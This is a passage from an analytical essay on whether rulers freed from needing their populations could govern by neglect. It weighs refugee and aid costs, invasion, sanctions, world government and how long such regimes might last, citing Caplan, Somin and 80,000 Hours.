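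Several changes could reverse this result. Cheap drones with a range of 100 km would make a 10 km band useless, and a band wide enough to stop them would cover up to 60 per cent of the country. If Mis-Understandings is right that machines can't hold a mine against a truly hostile population without mass killing, the ruler would face the same choice at every site. A ruler with no foreign buyers would also have no sales to lose.

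Better machines would make both killing and guarding easier, so rulers might have less reason to remove people even as they became more able to do it. A frightened ruler might choose surveillance instead. Caplan thinks totalitarian movements grow out of the belief that a grave danger demands great sacrifices, and he worries that fear of engineered pandemics, for example, could lead governments to watch everyone. Neglect could then turn into total control without the ruler removing anyone. In either case, the outcome would also depend on the ruler's scruples and on the people who had to carry out the order, if the job still needed people.

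### From one country to the whole world

The imagined country has about half a per cent of the world's people. If one in twenty left, other countries would have to take in 2 million refugees. Spending $50 a year on every resident would cost donors $2 billion a year. Neighbours could invade, as Rwanda and Uganda invaded Zaire, and buyers could refuse the ruler's exports, though outsiders often do none of these things.

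A major power with a billion people would be much harder to help. One in twenty would be 50 million people, more than all the refugees in the world today. Spending the same $50 on each of its billion people would cost $50 billion, about a quarter of what rich governments now give in aid, and the neglectful power might once have been a large donor itself. Its nuclear weapons would rule out an invasion, and sanctions would hurt the countries that imposed them. 80,000 Hours also raises the speculative danger that AI might let a state make threats it could never take back and so force others to recognise its regime forever. Foreign rivals would still limit what the ruler could do, and people in the hinterland would know that people in other countries lived differently.

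Two different arrangements could extend neglect to the whole world. In the first, many rulers would each neglect their own hinterland. People who left would only reach another neglected region, and no government would pay for aid. But rulers who feared one another might arm villagers in each other's territory, and any of them could lose a war.

In the second, one ruler governs everything. 80,000 Hours describes how a country might get there by outgrowing the rest. It would have to start with more than half of world output, give up much of its foreign trade, and stop its technology from leaking. No country now produces more than about a quarter of world output. If one reached half and then doubled its output every year while the rest of the world grew at 3 per cent, it would have 99 per cent within about seven years.

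In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government*, the law professor Ilya Somin says that people under a single world government would have nowhere to emigrate, no rival state to overthrow the regime, and no freer society to serve as an example. He supposes that a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, and says the risk over a century is 37 per cent. The risk is actually 63 per cent, because 37 per cent is the chance of avoiding dictatorship.

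A global regime with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have a good chance of lasting that long, a regime that ruled by neglect would have to keep the yearly risk far below 1 per cent. Caplan puts the chance of perpetual totalitarianism arising within the next thousand years at 5 per cent, and 80,000 Hours thinks it is much lower. Neither estimate is about rule by neglect, which would be easier to overthrow in some ways because the ruler sees less.

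The EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* counts a collapse of civilisation as existential only if it is both global and irreversible. Neglect in a single country would not be global, however many people died. Neglect by a single world ruler would be, and there would be no foreign armies or foreign examples like those that ended earlier tyrannies. Whether the collapse was irreversible would then depend largely on succession. Caplan worries that longer lifespans could postpone succession, and 80,000 Hours worries that AI systems could keep carrying out a dead ruler's wishes.
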